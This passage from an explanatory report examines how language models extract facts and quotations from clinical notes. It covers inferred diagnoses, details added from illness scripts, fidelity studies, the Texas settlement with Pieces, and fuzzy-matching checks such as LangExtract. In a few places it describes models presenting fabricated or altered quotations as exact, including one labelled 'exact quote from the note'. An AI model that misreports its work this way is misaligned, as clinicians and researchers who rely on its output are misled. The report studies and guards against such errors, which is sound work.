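If a note doesn't mention a problem, "no" is often a good guess, because clinicians don't list every problem that a patient lacks. A researcher who only needs to know which patients have a recorded finding can safely combine "no" and "not documented", and Murin recommends merging them on items where the distinction is unstable. The distinction matters when "no" will be used as evidence that someone checked for the finding.

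### Diagnoses inferred from treatment

A model asked for the man's medical history might return "hypertension" (high blood pressure) because he takes metoprolol. This would often be right, but doctors also prescribe metoprolol for angina, heart failure and abnormal heart rhythms, and the note does not give the reason.

The closest measurements concern tests and procedures. Sushil and colleagues found that GPT-4 most often went beyond the text when asked why a patient had one. For example, it stated that a PET/CT scan was done to evaluate metabolic activity, which is what the scan measures in any patient and does not explain why this patient's doctor ordered it. The oncologist rated 48% of the reasons for scans and 26% of the reasons for procedures as fully correct. The newer models in the CIRCA audit did much better on reasons, although that dataset covers planned actions, which are a different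 task.

Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues (2025) also found mostly errors of inference in *Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes*, a study of a 2023 version of GPT-4. They asked the model 1,422 questions about notes on breast, pancreatic and prostate cancer and told it to explain its reasoning step by step. Two annotators then looked for the first faulty step in each explanation. They found errors in 23.1% of the responses, and 85.4% of the errors were failures of reasoning, such as connecting facts wrongly or skipping a step. The rest were failures of comprehension, including invented information. Some questions asked for treatment recommendations, but the model was not much more accurate at simple extraction. On the prostate cancer notes, between 19.8% and 27.1% of its responses to extraction questions contained an error, depending on the stage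 of care in question.

Kenaston and colleagues named several types of error after human cognitive biases. The names describe patterns in the text and do not show that the model reasons as a doctor does. One type, "premature closure", covers appropriate answers that the model reached without enough evidence. "Hypertension" could count as premature closure even if the man does have high blood pressure. The 23.1% is therefore neither the share of answers that were wrong nor the share that contained an unsupported fact. Current models may well do better.

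### Content from the prompt's examples

Developers often put a few worked examples in the prompt to show the model what they want. One example might split the sentence "Lisinopril 10 mg daily for HTN" into a drug, a dose and a reason (hypertension). If the model then gives hypertension as the reason for a patient's metoprolol when the note states no reason, it may have taken the answer from the example or from its general knowledge of the drug, and the output doesn't show which. Copying "lisinopril" would be easier to notice, because that drug appears nowhere in the note.

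There is little evidence on how often this happens. Abumelha and colleagues put four to six examples in each prompt but did not measure whether content from the examples reappeared in the answers. *Evaluating ChatGPT on Medical Information Extraction Tasks* (Li and Zhu, 2026) generally used two examples with gpt-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, on English and Chinese medical text. In 11% to 18% of the sampled responses, depending on the dataset, the model failed to keep to the input and the permitted labels. Some of these failures may have involved the examples, but Li and Zhu do not break them down.

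Removing the examples could make other errors more common. In the study of Oxford hospital records, GPT-3.5 preserved the text much better with ten examples than with none. A developer can instead test for carry-over by giving the drug in an example a made-up name and searching the outputs for it. Earlier notes in the same conversation pose a similar risk because the previous patient's details are still in the model's input. Starting a new session for each patient avoids this.

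### Details that are typical of the condition

A model might also turn "SOB x3d" into "three days of progressive shortness of breath on exertion". The note does not include worsening or exertion. Both are common when heart failure causes breathlessness, so the extraction would support that diagnosis more strongly than the note does.

In a 2024 commentary in the medical journal JAMA, Goodman, Yi and Morgan describe an addition of this kind. In their example, recounted in the trade-press article *Researchers* (Healthcare Innovation), a chest X-ray report mentioned chills and a cough, and the model's summary added "fever". The added word completes an "illness script", a doctor's mental outline of how a disease usually presents. According to EHRIntelligence, another trade publication, it could lead a doctor to diagnose pneumonia when they otherwise might not have. This single example doesn't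 show how often such additions occur, but it does show why they are hard to notice, since a fever fits the other symptoms better than a random error would. In the study by Singh and colleagues, models similarly added "no known drug allergies" to patients' accounts, although that phrase is typical of the document rather than the disease.

Models can frequently add unsupported details when they have to write a complete document. *Quality, readability, and information fidelity* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied consent forms for 70 patients in Beijing who were receiving targeted drugs for rheumatic diseases. DeepSeek-V4-pro, a 2026 model, wrote the sections on the patient's situation, the benefits, the risks and the alternatives from an extract of the medical record. Two physicians checked each clinical statement in these texts, and in those written by the patients' own doctors, against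 the record. They found unsupported content in 19 of the model's 70 texts and in none of the doctors'. Most of the additions were plausible inferences that the model presented as facts about the patient.

Three other rheumatologists graded the same texts without knowing who had written them. They gave the model's texts a median score of 60 for overall quality, compared with 50 for the doctors'. They also had the case records and scored fidelity separately, but the difference in fidelity was small and not statistically significant. Even for specialists with access to the record, judging accuracy by general impression was evidently a poor substitute for checking each statement.

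### Additions and omissions

Omission can be the larger problem in a different task. Apartsin and Aperstein also tested five models on whole notes without marking where the planned actions were. The models left out stated details far more often than they invented new ones. They gave the condition attached to an action correctly in about 66% of the matched cases and omitted it in most of the others. On 24 notes in which an annotator had marked every planned action, all five models missed more actions than they added.

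Three of the five models had also supplied the unsupported times when the dataset was being built. At that stage they had hints from earlier annotations about where the actions were, which suggests that the balance between the two errors depends on the setup as well as the model. In a further test, all five models received the passage containing each action. When the passage included a time and the model returned one, it was correct in 75% to 84% of cases. The models had more trouble deciding whether the passage included a time.

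Training can reduce both unsupported and missed findings. Abumelha and colleagues trained Mistral Nemo, a small open model from 2024, on 700 of the students' notes in two phases. The first taught it to imitate experts' extractions. The second penalized it for wrong answers to which it had assigned a high probability, and more heavily for findings it had missed. They then tested it on 1,839 other notes, in which experts had marked 20,360 findings. The training reduced unsupported findings from 3,081 to 311 and missed ones from 6,376 to 708.

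The penalties account for only part of this improvement. A version trained in the first phase alone, on just 100 notes, already produced only 465 unsupported findings and missed 957. All the notes described the same ten exam cases, so the model was tested on cases it had seen in training. A hospital's notes would be far more varied. Many of the remaining "unsupported" findings resulted from gaps in the experts' annotations. For example, one note contained both "Denies dyspnea" and "negative shortness of breath", which mean the same thing. The experts had marked only the second, so extracting the first counted as an error.

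| Text and system | Added | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Student exam notes, untrained Mistral Nemo (Abumelha and colleagues) | 15.1% of findings | 31.3% of findings |
| Student exam notes, trained Mistral Nemo (Abumelha and colleagues) | 1.5% of findings | 3.5% of findings |
| Planned actions in 24 notes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Apartsin and Aperstein) | 13% of extracted actions | 20% of annotated actions |
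| Consent forms, DeepSeek-V4-pro (Xie and colleagues) | 27.1% of texts | 8.6% of texts |
| Consent forms, doctors (Xie and colleagues) | 0% of texts | 20.0% of texts |

The percentages count different things and are comparable only within a row or a study. The models that searched notes for particular items left out more than they added, while the model that wrote consent forms added more than it left out. The difference in omissions between that model and the doctors could be due to chance. A consent form has to cover every required topic, including ones on which the record is thin, which encourages a model to fill gaps. A developer who responds to omissions by requiring a value in every field may similarly end up with invented details in place of missing ones.

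Some omissions also create unsupported statements. One of the simulated consultations in CIRCA includes the sentence "If she is not better at that time, we will obtain an MRI." If the extraction drops the condition, the MRI becomes a definite plan. Dropping the question mark from "?CHF" similarly turns a possible diagnosis into a definite one. Neither error would show up in a count of invented words.

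### Whether a correct inference is harmless

Some users want inferences. A researcher looking for people with high blood pressure may reasonably include patients who take several drugs for it, even if their notes don't mention the diagnosis, and a reader without medical training may need to be told that a heart rate of 48 beats a minute is slow. Inference can also be at least as accurate as extraction. Kenaston and colleagues found that GPT-4 was less likely to make an error on questions that required it to combine the note with medical knowledge than on questions that required only extraction, after adjusting for the subject of the question and other factors. In Sushil and colleagues' study, the oncologist agreed with 91% of GPT-4's answers about which symptoms were due to cancer.

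A user cannot tell a model's correct inferences from its incorrect ones. Suppose a model lists hypertension for 100 patients because they take metoprolol, and 80 of them have it. The 20 false entries look the same as the 80 true ones, and a reader will probably assume that a clinician made all 100 diagnoses after measuring the patient's blood pressure. A doctor who knew that an entry was based only on a prescription could check it or give it less weight.

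An unsupported entry can mislead a researcher even if it is true. If the researcher is measuring how often doctors prescribe metoprolol for high blood pressure, patients whose diagnosis the model inferred from metoprolol will seem to confirm the link. The data would partly reflect the model's inferences rather than what doctors did.

Unmarked inferences are also difficult to withdraw. Suppose a model infers heart failure from the man's breathlessness and pending ultrasound, and someone adds it to his list of diagnoses. If the ultrasound then shows a healthy heart, his clinicians can stop suspecting heart failure, but nothing links the entry to the evidence behind it, so it may stay on the list long after they have ruled the condition out.

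These objections apply only to inferences that look like extracted facts. A form could have a separate field for entries such as "possible hypertension, inferred from metoprolol; no diagnosis stated", which would keep most of the benefit for the researcher looking for patients. The form should also let the model record that the note contains no answer. Xie and colleagues recommend keeping phrases such as "information not provided" in a draft until a doctor can complete it. Even a labelled inference is inappropriate for some purposes, such as drug-safety coding, where the rules restrict coders to the reported term.

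The labels depend on the model detecting when it has added something that is not in the note, which it may do poorly. When Li and Zhu asked gpt-3.5-turbo how confident it was in each answer, its average score on English clinical notes was 81.4 for correct answers and 81.1 for incorrect ones. Newer models may assess their answers more accurately, but a developer would have to test this. Requiring a source passage for every entry gives a reader something to check, but the passage may not support the entry. For example, a model could accurately quote "Metoprolol 25 mg BID" as its source for hypertension, even though that passage does not support the diagnosis.

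## Quotations and products that claim to be verbatim

A source passage helps a reader check an entry only if the passage is in the note. Suppose a hospital buys a tool that lists patients' drugs. For the man in the invented note, it displays "Metoprolol 50 mg BID" in quotation marks, with the model's comment "exact quote from the note" beside it. The company also promises verbatim quotations on its website. But the note gives the dose as 25 mg. The interface's quotation marks, the model's comment and the company's promise are three separate claims that the wording is exact, and each would need its own mechanism to make it true.

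### What would make each claim true

A model generates the words "exact quote" the same way it generates the quotation, one token at a time, and no step in that process checks the quotation against the note. In training text, such phrases usually accompany real quotations, so a model is likely to write them whether or not its copy is correct. The claim would be some evidence of accuracy if the model had used a search tool on the note and reported the result, but the tool's log would be better evidence.

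A model can also put quotation marks around text that does not appear in the source. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) reports on 40 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM to questions about a collection of non-clinical documents. Twelve answers contained unsupported content, including several made-up quotations. NotebookLM, which attaches explicit citations to its answers, had errors in 2 of 15 answers, compared with 10 of 25 for ChatGPT and Gemini combined. These samples are too small to rank the tools with confidence.

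Highlighting a passage in the note can look more reliable than it is, because what the highlight shows depends on the software's design. If the model supplies a paragraph number and the software highlights that paragraph, the reader learns which paragraph the model cited, but not whether it contains the quoted words.

Developers can make quotations trustworthy by having software search the source text for each one and remove any it cannot find. *Interaction-finder* describes a system that does this with biomedical articles, for example when looking for links between genes and diseases. Across 60 topics, the model extracted about 200,000 quotations. The software found 98% of them in the articles and discarded the rest, roughly 4,000.

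*VERGE* (2026) applies a similar check to clinical notes in a system that looks for symptoms of early-onset colorectal cancer. Software compares each quotation with the note, and the system sends back any that fail for another attempt. The comparison uses both exact matching and looser measures of similarity, so a user would need to know which of these a quotation must pass before the system marks it verified.

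Readers may not ask whether a quotation is real. *EviGen* (Li, Burre and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that predicts patients' outcomes and quotes their notes as evidence, and warns that a reviewer may trust a fluent, well-cited explanation that is wrong. In its pilot study, seven medical students rated explanations without access to the patients' records, so they had to assume that the quotations were real. A busy doctor who doesn't open the note is in much the same position.

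A company's promise of verbatim quotations also covers outputs that nobody has seen yet. The company could keep that promise by having software copy the text from the note instead of having the model regenerate it. It could also reject every quotation that doesn't exactly match the note, though some entries would then be missing. Without either safeguard, the promise is a prediction about how often the model will make mistakes, and the company would have to measure that on notes like the customer's.

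### Three models quoting from trial abstracts

*Show Your Work* (Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models quote exactly and whether having to quote changes their answers. It used the abstracts of 200 randomly chosen cancer trials, published in six major journals between 2005 and 2023. Three models from late 2025 read each title and abstract and decided whether the trial admitted patients with localised cancer, metastatic cancer (which has spread to other parts of the body), both or neither. The models could also answer "unclear".

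In one condition, the models returned only a label. In the other, they also had to quote supporting text from the abstract, unless they answered "unclear". Each model processed every abstract three times in each condition, for 600 runs per model per condition. The researchers sent every request separately, so a model that had to supply a quotation could not see its earlier answer. Software then collapsed repeated spaces, removed any outer quotation marks and accepted a quotation only if it appeared in the abstract as a continuous string.

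The published figures are shares of all runs, including those without a quotation. GPT-5.2, for example, returned a quotation in 84.3% of runs and a matching one in 83.3%, so about 98.8% of its quotations matched (83.3/84.3). The same calculation gives 97.2% for Gemini 3 Flash and 96.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. About 6 of GPT-5.2's 506 quotations failed, 16 of Gemini's 563 and 20 of Claude's 567. Some of these failures may have been harmless, since the test also rejects a quotation that joins two passages or differs slightly in formatting.

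| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, label only | 86.2% | 98.3% | 96.0% |
| Coverage, label and quotation | 84.3% | 92.8% | 94.5% |
| Accuracy, label only | 78.5% | 93.0% | 78.5% |
| Accuracy, label and quotation | 77.5% | 91.0% | 72.5% |
| Share of returned quotations that matched | 98.8% | 97.2% | 96.5% |
| Share of predictions that LLM judges found supported | 73.8–78.8% | 48.0–59.0% | 67.2–73.5% |

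Coverage, the share of runs with a valid label other than "unclear", fell for all three models when they had to quote, partly because each answered "unclear" about two percentage points more often. Gemini also produced more outputs in the wrong format (5.0% of runs, up from 1.5%). Some of the extra "unclear" answers may have been appropriate, because the models saw only abstracts, which did not always contain the answer, whereas human annotators had consulted the full articles to settle the correct labels.

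The accuracy figures compare each model's most common answer over three runs with the correct label. Only Claude's drop, from 78.5% to 72.5%, was statistically significant. The study does not establish why quoting made Claude less accurate, but it does show that a developer who adds quotations to a working system should measure its accuracy again.

For the support check, each of the three LLMs judged the answers of all three. The judge was given only the label and the quotation, and assessed whether the quotation was appropriate evidence for the label. The share of predictions judged to be supported ranged from 48.0% to 78.8%, depending on which model judged which, far below the 96.5% to 98.8% of quotations that matched.

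Part of this gap may arise because the judges saw only the label and the quotation. Suppose an abstract describes its patients as having metastatic bowel cancer, and a later sentence states that "eligible patients had received no previous chemotherapy". If the model quotes only the later sentence, the judge cannot tell how far the cancer had spread, although a reader of the whole abstract could. Some labels are also hard to support with one sentence. "Localised" means that the trial admitted patients with localised disease and excluded those with metastatic disease, and an abstract may never state both facts together. Judges with the full abstract would probably have accepted more of the answers. The lower figure is still more relevant to an interface that displays only a label and a quotation, because its users see no more than the judges did.

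The judges also disagreed with each other. GPT-5.2 accepted 48.0% of Gemini's predictions, while Gemini accepted 59.0% of its own. No clinician checked their decisions, so the percentages are rough. Each model rejected more than a quarter of its own predictions, so leniency towards its own work does not seem to have been the main problem.

A model can give a correct label and an exact quotation that doesn't adequately support it. Gemini had the most accurate labels, and in 86.2% of runs its label was correct and its quotation matched the abstract. Yet even the most lenient judge found only 59.0% of its predictions supported. In more than a quarter of its runs, Gemini must therefore have given a correct label with an exact quotation that this judge considered inadequate.

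Windisch and colleagues also tested whether either check could pick out the more accurate answers, as measured by the F1 score averaged over the four categories. Keeping only answers with matching quotations barely changed the scores, so an exact match was nearly useless as a sign that the label was right. Claude's score fell from 0.777 to 0.774, and the other two models' scores rose by 0.001. Keeping only the answers that a judge found supported raised Claude's score to between 0.856 and 0.917, but it discarded many answers, which a hospital could send to a person for review.

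Both checks would miss some errors, because a quotation can be exact and relevant but still lead to the wrong label when the source is incomplete. In seven of the nine cases where the two human annotators first disagreed, the abstract mentioned only metastatic disease, but the full article showed that patients with localised disease were also eligible. Most of the models' remaining errors were of this kind.

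The quotations also varied more between runs than the labels did. When Gemini processed the same abstract again, it usually gave the same label, but the quotations from two runs shared only 66% of their distinct words on average, compared with about 90% for the other models. If a reviewer approves an entry because of one quotation, a colleague who reruns the tool may see different evidence for it.

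### Quotations from clinical notes and guidelines

Trial abstracts are short and edited, with few typing errors, so clinical notes should be harder to quote verbatim. Two 2026 studies of real notes support this, but they used older or smaller models and different tests, so their results cannot be compared directly with the figures above.

In *Implicit Framing in Obstetric Counseling Notes*, Karacan, Di Eugenio and colleagues (2026) studied the notes of women who had previously had a caesarean. For 631 of them, the hospital's structured data did not fully record the type of cut in the womb, which affects whether a later vaginal birth is safe. The researchers had two models from 2024 search the notes for the type of cut, reasons against a vaginal birth and how earlier babies were delivered. The prompts required verbatim sentences, prohibited paraphrase and inference, and specified a JSON format.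 Software compared the returned text with the note, ignoring capitals, spacing and punctuation, and flagged any text it could not find. The researchers then read every flagged item.

With a short prompt, the larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, added nothing unsupported but still broke the instruction. About four in five of its flagged items on the type of cut were paraphrases, and the rest corrected the clinician's typing errors. Paraphrases in the study included expanding "hx" to "history". A researcher would probably welcome these changes, but a product that displayed the results in quotation marks would misquote the notes.

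The smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, did much worse with a longer prompt that included examples and repeated the rule about verbatim text. More than 40% of its outputs on earlier deliveries and on reasons against a vaginal birth contained unsupported content. With the short prompt, the model still sometimes added statements such as "incision type not specified", which was true of the note but not written in it.

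Li and colleagues set models the harder task of predicting an outcome from a patient's records and giving five reasons, each with a verbatim quotation from a note. An explanation passed only if all five citations pointed to real notes and all five quotations were at least 90% similar to the text of those notes. For predictions of death within a year of leaving hospital, the records averaged about 14,000 tokens. When the four models received the whole record, 9.0% to 39.6% of explanations passed, depending on the model. When Li and colleagues' system first selected a few important passages and presented them one by one, 55.7% to 72.9% passed.

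These figures apply to whole explanations rather than single quotations, because one failure was enough to reject an explanation. If failures were independent, a pass rate of 72.9% would mean that about 94% of individual quotations passed, since 0.94⁵ is approximately 0.73. If failures tended to occur together, the share could be lower. The similarity test was also a lenient fuzzy match. Under its formula, "metoprolol 50 mg" would score 94% against "metoprolol 25 mg" and pass, despite the doubled dose.

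Li and colleagues suggest that notes are hard to quote because their abbreviations and specialised terms are rare in pretraining text, and because later training favours readable output. Longer records also seem harder to quote. When models predicted autism and ADHD from children's whole records, which averaged over 100,000 tokens, pass rates ranged from 0.8% for Llama 3.1 8B to 43.2% for the best result. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones may handle long inputs better.

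Newer models can quote edited medical text almost perfectly. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had fourteen models answer 222 synthetic questions using sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models had to support each clinical claim with a short verbatim quotation. Software compared the quotations with the guidelines, allowing for marked omissions and small differences in formatting. Every quotation from Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash matched. Eleven of the models, including these two, had match rates above 94%, while three smaller models had rates between 66% and 79%.

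The gap between matching and support was even wider than in the trial abstracts. Claude Opus 5 supplied a matching quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but an LLM judge found that the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. The best model on this measure, GPT-5 mini, reached 78.3%. Most of the unsupported claims contained a detail missing from the quotation. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. Its quotation gave the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the starting week.

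The prompt was partly responsible, because it asked for short quotations. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues asked instead for a passage that supported every point in the claim, Claude Opus 5's share of fully supported claims rose to 54.0%. Most of the missing evidence was also in the guideline sections that the models had read. In a separate step, another model searched those sections for text supporting the missing details, and software confirmed that the text matched. With this evidence included, 85.1% of Claude Opus 5's claims were fully supported. The model had therefore not invented most of the details, but a reader who relied on its quotations couldn't have known that.

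### A schema that is supposed to ensure exact quotations

Developers often give a model a *tool schema*, a template that lists the fields an answer must contain and the type of value allowed in each. *Verbatim Citation Retrieval from Unstructured Documents* (2025) proposes using one to obtain exact quotations. It appeared on a website where inventors publish ideas to stop others from patenting them. A model first analyses a document to identify the sections relevant to a user's question. A model then uses the document, the question and this analysis to extract quotations in the schema's format. According to the abstract, this ensures that the quotations are exact and "in no way modified by the LLM". It recommends the method for legal, medical and insurance documents.

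An ordinary schema cannot ensure that quotations are verbatim. It might require a "quotation" field to contain text, but "Metoprolol 50 mg BID" would pass even if the note worded it differently, and so would a sentence that the model made up. A schema could guarantee exact wording if software rebuilt it for every document and listed each sentence as a permitted value. The abstract does not describe this form of constrained decoding, or any step in which software compares the quotations with the source. Pointing the model to the relevant sections first may well improve its quotations, but it does not guarantee exact wording.

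*Application of large language models to the annotation of cell lines* (Rogic, Mancarci and colleagues, 2026) tests quotations that models had to return in a fixed JSON format, which a tool schema enforced for the Claude models. The models identified the strains of mice used in genetics experiments and gave supporting quotations, which software then searched for in the records of 500 experiments. Over 98% of the quotations from each of four models matched when the software ignored punctuation, but GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 did notably worse when punctuation counted.

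Rogic and colleagues attribute the worse results to a tendency to summarise. But a summary would usually fail both searches, so much of the difference probably came from smaller changes, such as an added full stop or lines that the model had joined. Some of the quotations were not exact, even though the answers had the right format.

The same study shows how quotations can help curators catch errors. In one case, GPT-4o returned the mouse strain "FVB/NJ", although the record mentioned only "FVB". Its quotation contained the correct name, so a curator could see at once that the model had added "/NJ".

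### The Texas settlement over Pieces

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, makes software that summarises hospital patients' records and drafts clinical notes. In September 2024, it settled with the state of Texas over how it had advertised the software's accuracy. At least four major Texas hospitals had been sending the company patient data in real time, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024).

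The dispute between Texas and Pieces concerned errors in general, not exact quotation. Singer, Hutnik and colleagues (2024) report in *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* that Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. The state considered this figure "likely inaccurate" and alleged that the company had misled hospitals in breach of Texas's consumer protection law. Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that it had represented the rate accurately. The parties settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

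Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* explains that Pieces did not have to pay anything but accepted stricter requirements for its future marketing. Mondaq's *Generative AI Healthcare Company Settles With Texas AG* says the settlement requires the company to disclose known risks of error and, if it advertises a measure of accuracy, to explain what the measure means and how it calculated the figure.

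The advertised rate is hard to interpret without those explanations. The unit in "1 per 100,000" could be a word, a statement or a whole summary. If summaries average 200 words, one severe error per 100,000 words means one in every 500 summaries, 200 times the rate of one per 100,000 summaries. The rate also depends on which errors count as severe. A cardiologist might consider a lost question mark in "?CHF" severe, while the person who designed the test might not.

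A rate this low also takes a lot of work to demonstrate. Even if reviewers found no severe errors, they would have to compare about 300,000 independent outputs with patients' records to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. A later change in the model or the type of notes could make the result out of date.

A promise of verbatim quotations is much easier to keep, because software can compare every quotation with the note before anyone sees it. A company that does this should tell customers which differences the comparison ignores, and whether the product removes a quotation that fails, has the model try again, or displays the quotation with a warning. The company does not need to estimate how often its model misquotes.

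## Matching extracted text to the note

Software can search a note for every quotation or value that a model returns. This check takes little compute, gives the same result each time and is good at finding text that a model has made up. Because it compares only words, it also rejects some faithful rewording and accepts some serious errors.

### The matching procedure

A typical check has four steps:

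1. Software normalises the note and the extracted text by collapsing repeated spaces and converting everything to lower case. It keeps a record of where each character stood in the original note.
2. It searches for the extracted text as a continuous run of whole words (exact match).
3. If that fails, it looks for the most similar passage and gives it a score (fuzzy match).
4. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, it records where the passage starts and ends. Otherwise, it rejects the text or sends it to a person.

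The first two steps can produce false matches. If the software also removes punctuation, it cannot distinguish "?CHF" from "CHF". If it searches for characters instead of whole words, it will find "5 mg BID" inside "25 mg BID".

Fuzzy matches can count edited characters, as Levenshtein distance does, or compare tokens. A token here is a whole word or number, not one of the word pieces that a language model generates. The simplest token measure is *token overlap*, the share of the extracted tokens that also occur in the source, in any order:

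overlap = extracted tokens found in the source ÷ all extracted tokens

The *longest common subsequence* (LCS) also takes order into account. It is the longest series of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, although other tokens may come between them. Software finds its length by comparing ever longer beginnings of the two texts. If L(i, j) is the length for the first i tokens of the extraction and the first j tokens of the source, then:

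L(i, j) = L(i−1, j−1) + 1 if token i of the extraction is the same as token j of the source

L(i, j) = the larger of L(i−1, j) and L(i, j−1) if they differ

L is 0 when either text is empty. For "Metoprolol 50 mg BID" and "Metoprolol 25 mg BID", the length L reaches 1 at "metoprolol", stays at 1 because "50" and "25" don't match, and rises to 3 with "mg" and "BID". Dividing 3 by the four extracted tokens gives a *coverage* of 75%.

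### Results for the example note

The table applies both measures to possible outputs for the invented note:

> 62 y/o M, SOB x3d, denies CP. Metoprolol 25 mg BID held for HR 48. ?CHF, echo pending.

The calculation ignores punctuation and separates letters from digits, so "x3d" becomes "x", "3" and "d".

| Output | Token overlap | LCS coverage | Result at a 75% threshold | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
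| "SOB x3d" | 4 of 4 | 100% | exact match | yes |
| "metoprolol 25 mg twice a day, held" | 4 of 7 | 57% | rejected | yes |
| "shortness of breath for 3 days" | 2 of 6 | 17% | rejected | yes |
| "Metoprolol 25 mg BID", as a current drug | 4 of 4 | 100% | exact match | no |
| "CHF", as a diagnosis | 1 of 1 | 100% | exact match | no |
| "Metoprolol 50 mg BID" | 3 of 4 | 75% | fuzzy match | no |
| "no known drug allergies" | 0 of 4 | 0% | rejected | no |

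The check gives the wrong answer for five of the seven outputs. "Shortness of breath for 3 days" shares only "for" and "3" with the note, both partly by chance. The "for" comes from "held for HR 48", which is unrelated to breathlessness. The "for" also comes after the "3" in the note but before it in the output, so the LCS can include only one of them.

An LCS can also join words that have no connection. All three words of "metoprolol for CHF" occur in the note in that order, so its coverage is 100%, although the note never gives heart failure as the reason for the drug. A second rule, on the *density* of matched words, can catch this. Only three of the nine words from "Metoprolol" to "CHF" are matched, so a rule requiring at least half would reject the output.

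### Choosing a threshold

A higher threshold accepts fewer unfaithful outputs but rejects more faithful ones. At 50% coverage, the check rejects one of the three faithful outputs in the table and accepts three of the four unfaithful ones. At 75%, it also rejects the correct description of the withheld metoprolol and still accepts the wrong dose. At 80%, it rejects the wrong dose, but no threshold can reject the two unfaithful outputs that match the note exactly.

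The wrong dose scores higher than the correct description because every token counts equally. Replacing "25" with "50" adds one unmatched token, while writing out "BID" adds three. The same problem could arise with real notes. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a dataset that a language model extracted from American hospital discharge summaries, includes an error in which "Stents x2" became "Coronary Artery Stents", although the summary did not give the stents' location. One of the three extracted words matches the summary. The same line of the summary contains "R THA". Its faithful expansion, "right total hip arthroplasty" (a hip replacement), would have no matching words.

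A single error is harder to detect in a longer extraction. If a model changes one token out of n, the coverage is (n−1)/n. An extraction with one changed token passes a 75% threshold if it has at least four tokens, and a 90% threshold if it has at least ten. For example, "Reports chest pain at rest or on exertion" scores 88% against a note that has "Denies" in place of "Reports".

Numbers and negations therefore need their own rules. A number rule could require every number in the extraction to occur in the matched passage, whatever the overall score. This would reject "Metoprolol 50 mg BID". Searching the whole note for the number would be too lenient, because "metoprolol 48 mg" would pass by matching the heart rate of 48. The rule should also compare complete numbers, including their units, and treat "three" and "3" as equal.

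A negation rule could look for words such as "no", "denies" and "without" in both the extraction and the passage, and flag any that occur in only one of them. It also has to check the words around the match, because a model may return only "CP" from "denies CP". Adding question marks to the list would catch "?CHF", and adding "held" would catch the metoprolol. But no list will include every way clinicians express doubt or write that a drug was stopped.

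A developer should test any threshold on the text it will be applied to. *CHiRPE* (2026) tried three on 50 transcripts of clinical interviews, which two raters had divided into passages about different symptoms. Fuzzy matching was used to compare the software's divisions with the raters'. The average F1 score was 0.341 at a threshold of 70% and 0.817 at both 80% and 90%. These figures do not transfer to detecting wrong doses, which is a different task, but they show how much results can depend on the threshold.

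### How LangExtract places text

LangExtract, a free Python library that Google released in July 2025, searches the source for the text a model extracts and records its position. The developer supplies instructions and at least one worked example. The instructions in the sample prompt are to use exact text and not to paraphrase. *Introducing LangExtract* (Goel and Kiraly, 2025) traces the library's ideas to earlier work on medical text, and *LangExtract*, Google's page for health developers, describes a version that structures radiology reports.

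LangExtract's *Alignment and Spans*, the guide to an unofficial version in the programming language Elixir, sets out the matching rules. This version follows the behaviour of Google's version 1.6.0, and gives each extraction one of four statuses:

- *Exact* means that the words occur in the source as a continuous run, ignoring capitals.
- *Lesser*, a partial match, means that only the beginning of the extraction occurs there. The recorded position covers that beginning and nothing else.
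- *Fuzzy* means that a passage is similar enough under an LCS test. By default, coverage must be at least 75% and density at least one third. The software first removes some word endings, so that singular and plural forms match.
- *Not found* means that no passage met these conditions.

Google's LangExtract library moved to an LCS method for fuzzy matching in version 1.3.0 because it was faster, according to NewReleases' *github google/langextract v1.3.0*. The Elixir version also differs slightly from Google's in that it compares leftover extractions one at a time instead of together. A research team should record which version it used, because another version may assign the same output a different status.

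Under the Elixir version's rules, "Metoprolol 25 mg BID" is an exact match for the note. "Metoprolol 50 mg BID" is a lesser match because its first word occurs in the note and the software checks for lesser matches before fuzzy ones. The recorded position covers only "Metoprolol", so highlighting it doesn't warn the reader that the dose differs. If the developer turns off lesser matches, the 50 mg output becomes a fuzzy match because its coverage is exactly 75%. The guide advises developers who need verbatim text to compare the output with the source again.

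The check may not cover the dose. In the LangExtract usage guide, the example for "Patient takes lisinopril 10mg daily for hypertension" extracts "lisinopril" as the text and stores the dose and frequency as *attributes*, or extra details attached to the extraction. The Elixir guide warns that the library does not match attributes to the source and that developers should treat them as untrusted. A model that followed this example could return "Metoprolol" with a dose of 50 mg, and the status would be exact even if the note gave a different dose.

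When Google's library cannot match an extraction to the note, it leaves the position empty but keeps the extraction in the results. According to the LangExtract package page, an empty position can be a sign that the model took the content from the prompt's examples, and the page gives a line of code to filter out such extractions. The filter keeps every extraction that has a position, including lesser and fuzzy matches, so it would keep the 50 mg dose and discard "shortness of breath for 3 days". The usage guide lists paraphrase and matching failures alongside invented content as common reasons for an empty position, so an empty position alone does not show that the model invented the content.

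Matching failures can be frequent. The *Changelog* for the Elixir version of LangExtract reports that 49 extractions in one test had no position until the developers changed how the software splits text into tokens, which reduced the number to zero. Most of the improvement came from possessives. Previously, when a model returned the name "Tooke", the software failed to match it to "Tooke's" in the text.

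The new method also splits numbers at separators. If these include decimal points, "0.5 mg" becomes "0", ".", "5" and "mg". An extraction of "5 mg", ten times the dose in the note, would then match the last two tokens exactly and receive the best possible status.

### Repeated passages

An exact match may also point to the wrong place in the note. Suppose a note begins with "denies CP" and later records "CP overnight, relieved by nitrates". If a model correctly extracts "CP" from the second passage but the software links it to the first, a reader who checks the source will see a denial and may delete a correct entry.

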